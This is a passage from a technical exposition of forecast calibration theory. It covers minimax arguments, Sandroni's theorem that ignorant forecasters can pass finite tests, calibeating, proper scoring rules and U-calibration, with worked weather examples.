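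The forecaster also has to know T in advance to choose N. If T is unknown, the forecaster can again restart with finer and finer grids. Making each stage twice as long as the one before increases the bound by a constant factor but leaves the exponent at 2/3.

### No procedure

The minimax theorem guarantees that a good mixed strategy exists but doesn't identify it. The forecaster can't use the reply from the proof, because that requires knowing the adversary's strategy. If the forecaster guessed a strategy and rounded the probabilities it implies, the forecasts would be deterministic, and Dawid's adversary would make them miscalibrated.

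Linear programming can in principle find the best mixed strategy for any finite game. But with 1,000 rounds and ten possible forecasts in each round, the forecaster has 10^(2^1000 − 1) plans, even counting only those that depend on past outcomes alone. The exponent itself has 302 digits, so no computer could go through them all.

Fudenberg and Levine's daily games keep the calculation manageable because the forecaster chooses among N forecasts each day instead of among all plans for the whole game.

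Explicit procedures can match Hart's rate. The calculation in the previous section bounds the expected calibration error of Foster's forecaster with m intervals by √(mT) + T/(2m), which equals 1.5 T^(2/3) when m is the cube root of T. Hart's proof is therefore more useful for learning what is possible than for producing forecasts. It is also easy to adapt, because a different reply to a known adversary immediately gives a different guarantee.

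### Whether N³ rounds are necessary

For a forecaster who rounds the true probabilities, N³ is the right order. Qiao and Valiant show this with an adversary who uses a different chance of rain in each of T^(1/3) equally long periods. With a million days, the chance is 1% for the first 10,000 days, 2% for the next 10,000, and so on up to 100%. The forecaster can announce any whole percentage and gives the correct one every day, so rounding causes no error. But each forecast has its own bin of 10,000 days, and random gaps between the actual and expected number of rainy days can't cancel across bins. In the 50% bin, the average gap is about 40 days. Over all 100 bins, the expected calibration error is about 3,100, within a factor of about three of the guaranteed upper bound of 10,000. For general T, the expected error is about 0.31 T^(2/3).

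A different grid would not give this forecaster a better rate than T^(2/3). If there are fewer than T^(1/3) permitted forecasts, the adversary can keep the chance of rain on the border between two intervals, and rounding alone then produces an error of more than ½T^(2/3). If there are more, the adversary can choose about T^(1/3) of them, evenly spaced, and make each the true chance of rain for T^(2/3) days, which again produces an error of order T^(2/3).

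Yet a much cruder forecaster does far better in Qiao and Valiant's example by announcing 50.5% every day, the average chance of rain over the million days. This puts all the days in one bin, where the dry early periods offset the wet later ones. The only remaining error is the random variation in the total number of rainy days, which averages about 330 days. For general T, this forecaster's error is O(√T), even though their forecasts are off by up to 50 points. Qiao and Valiant note that the same method works whenever the chances of rain are fixed in advance and the days are independent.

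So a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and wants a low calibration error may do better by announcing something else. Hart's proof considers only the honest reply, apart from rounding, so the bound might be improved by considering other replies. The minimax theorem does not weaken the bound, because the smallest error a forecaster can guarantee against an unknown adversary equals the smallest error they can achieve against the worst adversary whose strategy they know. A better reply to every known adversary would therefore be enough to beat T^(2/3). Showing that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate would require a single adversary against whom every reply has an error of at least that order, even when the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy.

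Before 2020, the best lower bound on the expected error was of order √T, which an adversary can force by tossing a fair coin every day. This was far below the T^(2/3) that forecasters could guarantee. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while T^(2/3) is 10,000. Qiao and Valiant later raised the lower bound, and other researchers found forecasters that beat T^(2/3).

### The same argument for other tests

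The minimax step also works for losses that are not calibration scores. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, use it for a betting test like Vovk and Shen's. The forecaster fails this test if a sceptic who bets against the forecasts becomes infinitely rich.

Each day, before hearing the forecast, the sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p. Once the forecast and the weather are known, the sceptic gains S(p)(y_t − p). A forecaster who knew the true chance of rain, q, could announce p = q, and the sceptic's expected gain would be S(q)(q − q) = 0. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who doesn't know q can keep the expected gain as close to zero as they like by randomising over a fine enough grid of forecasts. If the forecaster makes the permitted expected gains shrink quickly enough from day to day, their sum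 is finite, and the sceptic has probability zero of becoming infinitely rich.

Calibration is a special case, because some betting strategies make the sceptic infinitely rich whenever the forecaster is miscalibrated. Other strategies test finer properties, such as whether the frequency of rain approaches the average forecast as quickly as probability theory predicts. Vovk and Shafer show that the forecaster can pass any test of this kind, not only calibration, as long as the sceptic reveals each day's stakes before the forecast. They say that earlier papers, including Foster and Vohra's 1998 paper, used the same technique.

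## Sandroni's theorem that an ignorant forecaster can pass any finite test

Foster and Vohra's forecaster is calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, so a tester can't use calibration to find out whether a forecaster knows anything. Calibration may be too weak a test, so economists looked for a harder one that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass and an ignorant one would fail. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, describes this work as "strategic hypothesis testing", because the ignorant forecaster knows the test and chooses forecasts to pass it.

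### Checking rules

Comparing forecasts with outcomes on selected days can make the test harder. In an example from Foster and Vohra, two rainy days always alternate with two dry ones, and a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

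It rains on half of all days, half of the odd days and half of the even days, so the forecaster passes all three tests. But it always rains on the day after two dry days, so a tester who looks only at such days will fail the forecaster.

A checking rule, which is the same as Dawid's selection rule, decides from the record so far whether the next day counts. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proved that for any countable list of rules based on past weather, a single forecaster can pass them all on every sequence without randomising.

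For rain or no rain, Lehrer's method is simple. Suppose a rule has selected n days so far, with an average miss of e. If it also selects today, and today's miss is x, then e² changes by

2ex/(n + 1) − 2e²/(n + 1) + (x − e)²/(n + 1)².

The last term adds up to a finite amount over all days, and the middle term pulls e towards zero. Only the first term can cause lasting trouble, and the forecaster can control its sign. They add up e/(n + 1) over all the rules that select today. If the sum is positive, they announce 100%, so that x can't be positive. Otherwise they announce 0%, so that x can't be negative. The first terms then never add up to more than zero, and the average miss goes to zero for every rule that keeps selecting days. (For an infinite list, the forecaster gives the rules weights with a finite sum.)

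Suppose the rule "even days" has selected nine days with an average miss of +0.2, and the rule "days after rain" has selected four with an average miss of −0.2. If both select today, the sum is 0.2/10 − 0.2/5 = −0.02, so the forecaster announces 0%. The second rule counts for more because one day changes its average more.

This forecaster announces only 0% or 100%. Dawid's adversary, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, can make every forecast wrong, but the forecaster still passes every rule on the list because the errors in the two directions cancel.

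To catch this, the tester must also separate the days by forecast. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, divide the days that each rule selects according to the interval containing the forecast. Their forecaster has to randomise, but it passes the test on every sequence for any countable list of rules and any countable set of intervals.

The list can include every rule that a computer program could carry out. To pass, the forecaster must pick up any pattern that a rule on the list isolates, which takes more than the hedging described in earlier sections. In the example above, the forecasts after two dry days must average close to 100% in the long run. An ignorant forecaster can therefore end up with good forecasts in simple weather, although the theorem doesn't establish how soon.

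The betting version by Vovk and Shafer also covers many tests at once. A sceptic with a countable list of betting strategies puts half of the starting money on the first, a quarter on the second, and so on. If the money in any one strategy grows without limit, so does the sceptic's total, so a forecaster who withstands the combined strategy withstands every strategy on the list. Any formal language can express only countably many tests, so in theory one combined strategy could include them all. In practice, the thirtieth strategy starts with about a billionth of the money and has to multiply it about a billionfold to double the sceptic's fortune.

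### Looking back and looking forward

Over a long enough period, a calibrated forecaster's past forecasts are consistent with the outcomes. Merging is the corresponding property for the future. A forecaster's distribution merges with the true one if the forecaster's probabilities for future events eventually become close to the true probabilities.

The hedging forecaster is calibrated without merging, since they never notice even that wet and dry days are alternating.

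Foster and Vohra report that if a forecaster were calibrated for all checking rules, not just countably many, their forecasts would merge with the truth. A test that required this would separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones. But there are uncountably many rules, so a tester can't write them all down or apply them all to a finite record.

### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered all possible tests instead of looking for a better one. A test here is any function that takes a sequence of forecasts and outcomes and returns "pass" or "fail". The theorem makes two assumptions about it:

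- The test is finite, meaning that it gives its result after a fixed number of rounds T.
- The test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε. Whatever distribution generates the weather, a forecaster who announces its conditional probabilities passes with at least this probability.

Under these assumptions, there is a randomised forecaster who knows nothing about the weather and passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

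*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) describes a test that looks hard for an ignorant forecaster to pass. The forecaster gets a penalty for every rainy day with a forecast below 50% and every dry day with a forecast of 50% or more, and a credit for every other day. They fail if penalties exceed credits by more than a small fraction of the number of days. An informed forecaster expects at least as many credits as penalties, and so passes with high probability if the test is long enough. Dawid's adversary would give a deterministic forecaster a penalty every day.

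Yet an ignorant forecaster can pass by announcing only 25% and 75%. Suppose their low forecasts have so far received two more penalties than credits, and their high forecasts six more. They announce 25% with probability 6/8 and 75% with probability 2/8. As with forecast hedging, the expected cross term in the increase of the sum of squared balances is then zero. If it rains, half the cross term is 6/8 × 2 − 2/8 × 6 = 0, and if it stays dry, the signs reverse and the total is still zero. Both balances therefore stay small compared with the number of rounds.

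Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, apply results of this kind to contracts. A client pays a forecaster a fee in advance and imposes a penalty if the forecaster later fails the test. Suppose ε is 5% and the penalty is 20,000 dollars. An informed forecaster expects to lose at most 1,000 dollars, whatever the true distribution, and so will accept a fee slightly above that. But an ignorant forecaster can also keep the expected penalty to about 1,000 dollars, whatever the weather, so both will accept the same contract, and raising the penalty would deter both.

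### Why the theorem holds

The simplest case is a test that lasts one day, again with ε = 5%. If the test failed a forecast of 30% whenever it rained, a forecaster who knew that the true probability was 30% would fail 30% of the time, which is too often. The test can therefore fail a forecast on a rainy day only if the forecast is 5% or less, and on a dry day only if it is 95% or more, so anyone who announces 50% is certain to pass.

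A forecaster who announces 50% every day may not pass a longer test. Over ten days, this forecaster gives rain every day a probability of only 1 in 1,024, so the test can fail them if it does rain every day. To pass, an ignorant forecaster has to adjust the forecasts to the weather so far.

Consider a game in which the forecaster wins 1 by passing the test and 0 by failing, while the adversary chooses the weather. As in Hart's proof, suppose first that the forecaster knows the adversary's mixed strategy. The forecaster can then announce the true conditional probabilities, which pass with probability at least 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can guarantee the same probability of passing without knowing the strategy.

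Hart's proof required bounds on rounding and chance errors, but this argument requires only that the true distribution passes the test. It also uses the fact that a lottery between distributions is itself a distribution, so even the previous section's adversary, who tosses one coin to choose between permanent rain and permanent drought, follows a distribution that the forecaster can announce as the truth.

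The forecaster can choose among infinitely many forecasts, so von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply directly. Sandroni used Ky Fan's more general minimax theorem from 1953. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, instead rounds the forecasts, more finely each day, so that only finitely many are possible on any day. If the forecast on day t is within δ/2^t of the true probability, then weather can be simulated from the rounded forecasts so that it matches the real weather on every day with probability at least 1 − δ. The rounded forecasts are the true probabilities for the simulated weather, so they pass the test on it with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore pass on the real weather with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, even if the test gives very different results for forecasts of 30% and 30.001%.

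### Tests without a deadline

Dekel and Feinberg (2006) dropped the assumption that the test is finite and found a test that an ignorant forecaster can't pass. Their forecaster must also state a complete distribution P before the first day, instead of making one forecast at a time. For each P, they choose a set of weather sequences that has probability one under P but probability zero under almost every other distribution (in the topological sense that Belot used). The forecaster passes if the actual infinite sequence lies in this set.

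Dekel and Feinberg needed the continuum hypothesis to prove that some test of this kind defeats every random choice of P. The hypothesis is an assumption about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) did not need it in *A nonmanipulable test*.

These tests are of little practical use, because they can take arbitrarily long to expose an ignorant forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that for any test that passes the truth, and any number of days chosen in advance, an ignorant forecaster can avoid failing for that many days with probability close to 1 − ε. A client who has to decide by a fixed date, say within ten years, therefore still faces the problem Sandroni's theorem describes.

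An infinite record helps the tester only in a limited sense. Under the test in *A nonmanipulable test*, every ignorant forecaster fails on a topologically large set of sequences. But given any one distribution for the weather in advance, the forecaster can choose a strategy that makes the set of sequences on which they are likely to fail arbitrarily improbable under that distribution. As in Belot's theorem, failure can be topologically typical and still very unlikely.

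Dekel and Feinberg changed both the deadline and the kind of forecast, so it isn't obvious which change matters. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* answers this by removing only the deadline. The forecaster hands over a complete distribution, and the tester may fail them on any day, but only on the basis of the weather and the forecasts up to that day. The tester may not yet use predictions about later days, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after". Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant forecaster can pass every such test that passes anyone who reports the true distribution. To expose an ignorant forecaster, the tester therefore has to use predictions for which there are no data yet.

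Shmaya extends this result to tests that use the whole infinite record of daily forecasts, provided the tests are Borel, a technical condition that the usual calibration tests meet. The extension fails if the forecasts are about an event that no finite record can settle. Suppose the forecaster must announce every day the probability that it will rain on infinitely many days, and passes if these forecasts converge to 100% if the event occurs and to 0% if it doesn't. An informed forecaster passes with probability one.

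An adversary can defeat any deterministic forecaster in this game by making it rain only on days when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecast is below 50% on infinitely many days, it rains infinitely often, but the forecasts don't approach 100%. If the forecast is below 50% on only finitely many days, the rain eventually stops for good, but the forecasts stay at 50% or above from then on. Shmaya shows that any forecaster who randomises still passes with probability at most 1/2 on some sequence. However, no tester can ever see the result, because it depends on the whole infinite sequence.

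### Ruling out some kinds of weather

A tester can also drop the requirement that an informed forecaster be likely to pass whatever the truth is. Suppose the tester knows that the chance of rain is either 90% every day or 10% every day, and makes the forecaster announce one of these two distributions. After 100 days, a forecaster who announced 90% passes if it rained on more than half of them, and one who announced 10% passes if it didn't. An informed forecaster is nearly certain to pass, but an ignorant one has to guess and can't guarantee a probability of passing much above 1/2.

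Under Sandroni's assumptions, the ignorant forecaster could have started at 50% and adjusted to the weather. Those forecasts would be correct for a lottery between the two distributions, but the tester has excluded it. Restrictions that allow such lotteries may not help the tester. For example, Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant forecaster can still delay failure for as long as they like if the tester allows only exchangeable distributions, in which the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect the probabilities.

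The example with two distributions is artificial, because the tester could learn from the weather alone which one is true. Olszewski and Sandroni give another in which the tester excludes only distributions whose forecasts are too close to 50% too much of the time. A forecaster passes if their distribution gave the actual record, say, 100 times the probability that a fair coin gives it. If the weather actually follows a fair coin, every permitted distribution is likely to fail, and so is any random choice among them. So there is at least one sequence on which the ignorant forecaster is likely to fail. The distribution that gives that sequence probability 1 is permitted, so it could be the true one.

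The drawback is that an honest forecaster whose true probabilities are near 50% fails automatically. In *Mostly Calibrated*, Feinberg and Lambert (2011) construct a calibration-based test that ignorant forecasters can't reliably pass and that fails informed forecasters only for a topologically small set of true distributions. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the tester cares about the distributions in that set, which can matter even though the set is topologically small.

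### Limits on computation

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the forecaster can carry out any calculation, however long. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra dropped this assumption in 2009 with a test based on factoring. The tester reads the outcomes as binary digits that spell out a large number and then a list of factors, and only has to multiply the factors to check them. If they are correct, a forecaster who did not give those factors a high probability fails. An informed forecaster seldom fails, because correct factors seldom appear when their true probability is low. To pass reliably on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to find the factors before they appear, and much commercial encryption relies on the assumption that nobody can factor large numbers quickly.

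Hu and Shmaya obtain a stronger result by constructing a test that a computer program can carry out but that no computable forecasting strategy is guaranteed to pass, even with unlimited time and memory. An ignorant forecaster could pass every computable test with the help of a device that determines whether any given program eventually stops, but no program can do this.

Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a forecaster that passes a simple test is vastly more complicated than the test. This is reasonable, but predicting some weather may require a complicated forecaster, so complexity alone doesn't show that a forecaster is ignorant.

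### Secret tests and rival forecasters

The ignorant forecaster also has to know the test. They can still pass if the tester picks one at random from a known list with known probabilities, because they can treat the random choice as a single test that also passes a forecaster who knows the true distribution.

It can help to keep the probabilities secret too. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with two days, and so four possible records. The tester picks one of the four and fails the forecaster if that record occurs and the forecaster had given it a probability below 5/8. This test tolerates a high probability of failing a forecaster who reports the true distribution, with ε = 5/8. A forecaster who knows which record the tester picked can be certain to pass by giving it a probability of 5/8. But no distribution gives more than one record a probability of at least 5/8, so however the forecaster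 randomises, at least one record gets that much with probability at most 1/4. A tester who anticipates the forecaster's method can pick that record, and if it occurs, the forecaster passes with probability at most 1/4. Each side benefits from knowing the other's plan first, and the game may have no equilibrium.

A second forecaster can serve as a secret test. Suppose A announces 80% and B announces 50% on the same 30 days, and it rains on 24 of them. This record is 1.6²⁴ × 0.4⁶ ≈ 325 times as probable under A's forecasts as under B's. If B had been announcing the true probabilities, the chance of this ratio ever reaching 325 would have been at most 1 in 325. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed that if one of the two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a comparison of this kind can identify which one within a fixed, finite time.

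Foster and Vohra also describe a cross-calibration test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, which groups days by the forecasts of two people, A and B. On the days when A says 80% and B says 50%, the frequency of rain can't match both forecasts. An ignorant forecaster could prepare for this if they knew their rival's method, but they usually don't know it.

Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by comparing Brier scores. This avoids the difficulty of setting a fixed pass mark, since even a perfectly informed forecaster of a fair coin scores 0.25. But all these comparisons drop the assumption that the tester has only one forecaster, and they are reliable only if at least one forecaster knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2009 that if a test is sure to select a forecaster who knows the truth, several ignorant forecasters can each pass it, without coordinating and whatever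 the weather does.

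## Calibeating and the value of calibration for decisions

An ignorant forecaster can pass calibration tests and, by Sandroni's theorem, any other finite test that reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Foster and Hart therefore argue that forecasters show expertise by sorting similar days into the same bin, which lowers the refinement score R. Suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days, so that after a dry day and then a wet day, the chance of rain the next day is 90%. A forecaster who has noticed this pattern can put the days that follow it in their own bin. The variance in that bin is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whatever probability the forecaster announces for those days.

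This forecaster could guarantee calibration by hedging, but would then have to ignore the pattern. Foster and Hart therefore asked whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing expertise.

### Correcting another forecaster's numbers

This is easy in hindsight, because relabelling each bin with its observed frequency removes the squared calibration score K and leaves R unchanged, but those frequencies are known only at the end.

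Calibeating means achieving the same improvement day by day. The calibeater hears the original forecaster's number each morning and then announces their own. They succeed if, whatever the weather and whatever the original forecasts,

Brier score of the calibeater ≤ R of the original forecaster + an error that goes to zero.

The original forecaster's Brier score is R + K, so the calibeater beats the original forecaster by at least K in the long run, which is where the name comes from.

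In Foster and Hart's procedure, the calibeater announces the frequency of rain on all earlier days that had the same original forecast. The first time a forecast value appears, the calibeater can announce any probability. The procedure needs no random draws.

Suppose a forecaster announces 80% on half the days and 20% on the other half, but it rains on 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Both bins are off by 20 points, so K is 0.04. The variance in each bin is 0.6 × 0.4, so R is 0.24, and the Brier score is 0.28. Announcing 50% every day would have scored 0.25, which is better, because sorting the days into two bins lowers the score by only 0.01 while the overconfidence adds 0.04. The calibeater's forecasts approach 60% and 40%, and their Brier score approaches 0.24.

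The calibeater may do worse at first. Here are five days from the 80% bin, with 50% as the arbitrary first forecast.

| Day in the bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Calibeater's forecast | 50% | 100% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Squared miss | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The squared errors add up to 2.17. Forecasting 80% every day would have given 1.40, and forecasting 60% every day, the best fixed forecast in hindsight, would have given 1.20.

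To bound this excess, let S be the sum of squared distances between the outcomes in a bin and their average. S is the bin's contribution to R before dividing by T. If the n-th outcome differs by d from the average of the earlier ones, the average moves by d/n, and S grows by

d² − n(d/n)² = (1 − 1/n)d².

In the table, S grows by 0, 0.50, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.45, which adds up to 1.20. The calibeater's squared miss is d², so it exceeds the growth in S by d²/n, which is at most 1/n. Over n days in one bin, the excess is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or at most 1 + ln n. If the original forecaster uses m different numbers, the calibeater's Brier score exceeds R by at most

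m(ln T + 1)/T.

With two bins, this is 0.038 after a year of daily forecasts and 0.002 after 10,000 days. The calibeater in the example needs to make up 0.04, so they are certain to be ahead after a year if the frequencies by then are 60% and 40%.

The bound falls to a quarter of its size if the calibeater starts each bin with half an imaginary rainy day and half an imaginary dry one, and so announces (r + 1/2)/(n + 1) after r rainy days out of n. Foster and Hart show that this guarantee is essentially the best possible, because an adversary who secretly draws a chance of rain close to 50% for each bin can force an error of about m ln(T/m)/(4T).

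The calibeater uses the original forecasts only for sorting, so they need not be sensible probabilities. For example, the numbers given by Yates's Dow Jones analyst make no sense as probabilities, but they sort the days perfectly and would be very useful to a calibeater. Once each of the eleven values 0, 0.1, ..., 1 has appeared, the calibeater's forecasts are always right.

The guarantee requires the number of bins to grow more slowly than the number of days. A forecaster who never repeats a forecast has an R of zero, even without knowing anything, because each bin holds a single day. No calibeater can match that score against every sequence.

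### Calibeating with calibrated forecasts

The calibeater's own forecasts need not be calibrated. A running average seldom returns to exactly the same value, so many of the calibeater's bins hold only one day. Another forecaster could then calibeat the calibeater, and so on.

Calibration amounts to calibeating oneself, because a forecaster whose Brier score equals their own R has a K of zero. To do this with running averages, the forecaster would have to find a number p such that it has rained on a fraction p of the days with forecast p. Such a number may not exist, so the forecaster has to choose at random between neighbouring values.

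Foster and Hart combine calibeating with calibration by keeping a separate hedging table for each number that the original forecaster uses. In the example, the calibeater has one table for the 80% days and another for the 20% days. This groups the days by both the original and the new forecast, which Foster and Hart call a joint binning. Splitting a bin never increases R, since the average of each part fits that part at least as well as the common average. The R of the joint binning is therefore no higher than the original forecaster's R or the calibeater's own. Hedging brings the calibeater's Brier score close to the joint R, which ensures both calibeating and calibration.

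If the permitted forecasts are 1/N apart, the error in both guarantees is of order 1/N² + mN ln(T)/T. The best choice of N makes this about (m/T)^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The running average alone has an error of order m ln(T)/T, so requiring calibration makes calibeating considerably slower.

Chen, Huang and colleagues avoid most of this slowdown in *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026). Their forecaster mixes two rules, one that follows a calibeater and one that corrects the forecaster's own record. The weights strongly favour the calibeater, so the total squared loss exceeds the calibeater's by only about ln T but may exceed the correcting rule's by about √T. This keeps the fast calibeating rate, but K falls only like T^(−1/2) instead of T^(−2/3), again ignoring logarithms. They leave open whether a forecaster can achieve both fast rates at once.

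The same methods work with several original forecasters. Foster and Hart sort the days by the combination of forecasts, but ten forecasters who each use eleven numbers have about 26 billion combinations. Chen and colleagues instead run one calibeater for each forecaster and give more weight to the calibeaters that have done well. With N forecasters, the total error is of order ln N + m ln T. This is far smaller than the error from sorting by combination, but the method only ensures a score close to the best single forecaster's R. If it rains exactly when two forecasters disagree, each forecast may be useless alone even though the two together predict the weather perfectly.

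### Beyond the Brier score

R is also the Brier score that the original forecaster would have had with the best fixed number in each bin, chosen in hindsight. Calibeating therefore means doing almost as well as the best fixed forecast in every bin. Learning theorists call the shortfall from such a benchmark "regret" and have many methods for keeping it small. Chen and colleagues, and independently Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta (2026) in *Calibeating for General Proper Losses*, observed that running a separate copy of any of these methods in each bin produces a calibeater. Chen and colleagues also proved that if no method can achieve regret below a certain level, no calibeater can do better than that level added up over the bins.

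Calibeating can be defined for any proper score because regret can. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart ask which guarantees for the Brier score hold for every bounded proper score at once.

A forecaster whose K_T goes to zero is calibrated under every bounded proper score. Under such a score, the extra penalty for announcing p when the frequency is a is at most a constant times the distance between a and p, so the average extra penalty over all days is at most the same constant times K_T.

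Calibeating does not carry over. Foster and Hart's counterexample has ten days, five of them rainy, and two forecasters who are both perfectly calibrated.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% on five days (one rainy), 80% on five days (four rainy) | 0.16 | 2 |
| B | 0% on two days, 100% on two days, 50% on six days (three rainy) | 0.15 | 3 |

B has a lower Brier score and therefore calibeats A. But A does slightly better under the spherical score, another standard proper score, with a penalty of 0.1754 to B's 0.1757. A's advantage is much larger for someone who only has to guess each day whether it will rain, because they guess wrong on two days with A's forecasts and on three with B's. Neither forecaster is at least as refined as the other in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense, so the ranking depends on the score.

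The joint binning fixes this. In the counterexample, it was dry on every day when A announced 20% and B announced 50%. B's 50% is correct for its bin as a whole but too high on those days. If B had kept a separate hedging table for each of A's forecasts, it would have had to correct this error. A forecaster who is calibrated within every joint bin is calibrated there under every bounded proper score, and the joint R is no higher than A's under each of these scores. Foster and Hart's calibrated calibeater therefore already calibeats under all of them.

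The running average does so only for scores that change gradually with the forecast. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, and the original forecaster always announces the same number. If the calibeater starts at 50%, their forecast is 50% before every dry day and slightly lower before every wet one. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% is wrong every day, while someone who always takes one is wrong only half the time.

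The logarithmic score poses a different problem because it is unbounded. It gives an infinite penalty for forecasting a 0% chance of rain before a rainy day, which a running average does if the first day in a bin is dry and the second is wet. Fichtl and colleagues avoid such extremes by modifying the average. The same forecasts then calibeat under the logarithmic score, the Brier score and all gradually changing scores, with a total error of order ln T in each bin.

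### Acting on the forecasts

Proper scores also measure what forecasts are worth to the people who use them. Suppose a market trader can pay 3 to cover a stall, and loses 10 if it rains on an uncovered one. Covering is cheaper on average when the chance of rain is above 30%. On days when the forecaster announces 20% but it rains 40% of the time, a trader who follows the forecast leaves the stall uncovered, which costs 4 a day on average instead of 3. A trader with a threshold of 50% would lose nothing from this error, because 20% and 40% lead to the same choice.

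Any decision based on a forecast defines a score. The penalty for a forecast is the loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. This score is proper because forecasting the true probability leads to an action with the lowest expected loss. In a bin with forecast p and observed frequency a, the best action in hindsight is the best one for a, so the extra loss from acting on p is the calibration penalty for that bin. Foster and Hart conclude that the user's regret equals the calibration score computed with the user's own scoring rule. Forecasts are therefore calibrated under every bounded proper score if and only if every user with bounded gains and losses has no regret in the long run. Ordinary calibration implies calibration under all these scores, so it is enough to guarantee that none of these users has regret in the long run.

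Regret here compares the user's results with those of the best rule that assigns an action to each forecast value, such as "cover the stall at 20% as well". A calibeater who succeeds under the user's score reduces the user's loss by at least this regret. For the trader, the regret is 1 on each day with a 20% forecast. But forecasts that leave no regret aren't necessarily valuable. If wet and dry days alternate and the forecast is always 50%, the trader has no regret but pays 3 every day. With exact forecasts, they would pay 3 only on wet days.

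### Low regret for every user

In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) require low regret directly, but they measure each user's regret against an easier benchmark, the best single action for the whole record, such as covering the stall every day. The U-calibration error is the largest total regret of any user whose gains and losses lie between −1 and 1.

A good Brier score does not guarantee a small U-calibration error. In one of their examples, it rains on half the days, and a forecaster who announces only 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for announcing 50% every day. A user can bet on rain, gaining 0.9 if it rains and losing 0.1 if it doesn't, or take the opposite bet. Betting on rain every day earns 0.4 a day on average, while following the forecasts earns only 0.3. This is because it rains on 20% of the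 days when the forecaster announces 0%, and a user who knew the chance was 20% would still bet on rain.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that calibration prevents such losses, since the U-calibration error is at most 4 × calerr(T). Hart's rate therefore limits every user's regret to order T^(2/3). But regret can be low without calibration. If a forecaster correctly announces 50% every day, moving each forecast a tiny, different distance towards that day's outcome makes no proper score worse. It does, however, give every day its own bin, which raises the calibration error from zero to almost T/2.

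Because U-calibration tolerates such changes, a forecaster can achieve it faster than calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a forecaster with an expected U-calibration error of order √T, whereas Qiao and Valiant proved that no forecaster can keep the calibration error to that order. Even a forecaster who knew the user's gains and losses in advance could not generally guarantee a better rate than √T.

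The construction starts with users who have two actions and switch between them at a threshold v, like the trader. Every bounded proper score is a weighted sum of the scores of such users, apart from a part that does not affect regret. It is therefore enough to keep the regret low for every threshold. For any one user, a standard learning method called Hedge does this by choosing actions at random and strongly favouring those that would have paid best so far. Kleinberg and colleagues draw the forecast so that users with every threshold act with exactly the probabilities that Hedge would give them. If a is the frequency of rain before round t, the forecast is at most v with probability

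1/(1 + e^(−2(t − 1)(v − a)/√T)), for v below 1.

This is a running average with some noise. Halfway through 10,000 days, the forecast is within two points of the average about three quarters of the time. The noise solves the problem of alternating wet and dry days, because the forecast is above 50% before about half of the wet days and about half of the dry days. Some randomness is necessary, because if the forecasts are deterministic, Dawid's adversary can make every guess wrong for a user with a threshold of 50%.

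The advantage over calibration grows with the number of possible outcomes, k. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2024) shows that the best guarantee for each user's expected regret over T rounds is of order √(kT). Its forecaster adds a random number of imaginary outcomes of each kind to the record before taking the average. The calibration procedures the paper cites for comparison have an error of order T^(k/(k+1)). With ten outcomes and a million rounds, these expressions are about 3,200 and 285,000.

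U-calibration is faster partly because it is a weaker requirement. When half the days are wet, the cautious forecaster, who announces 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one, has a U-calibration error of zero despite being miscalibrated. A trader who can cover the stall for 0.5 instead of 3 does so whenever the forecast is above 5%, which is every day. No single action repeated every day would have cost less, so the trader has no regret by this standard. But leaving the stall uncovered on the days with a 10% forecast, which were all dry, would have halved the cost.

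Kleinberg and colleagues show that every miscalibrated record has a user who could have gained in this way. They think this matters most when someone with an interest in the user's actions controls the outcomes, as in a game, and that the benefit is less obvious for weather. The trader's loss is a counterexample, although a calibeater could prevent it. Chen and colleagues show that running Luo and colleagues' forecaster separately in each of the original forecaster's m bins calibeats under every bounded proper score, with a total expected error of order √(mT) for two outcomes. When this method is applied to the cautious forecaster's two bins, the new forecasts approach 100% and 0%, and the trader can eventually stop covering the stall on dry days.

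## Qiao and Valiant's lower bound

Qiao and Valiant proved that an adversary can force any forecaster to have a calibration error of order at least T^0.528. This was the first improvement on the √T bound, which follows from choosing outcomes by coin toss. The exponent is only slightly above 1/2, but it means that no forecaster can guarantee a calibration error of order √T, even though a forecaster can keep every user's regret to that order.

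### What coin tosses force

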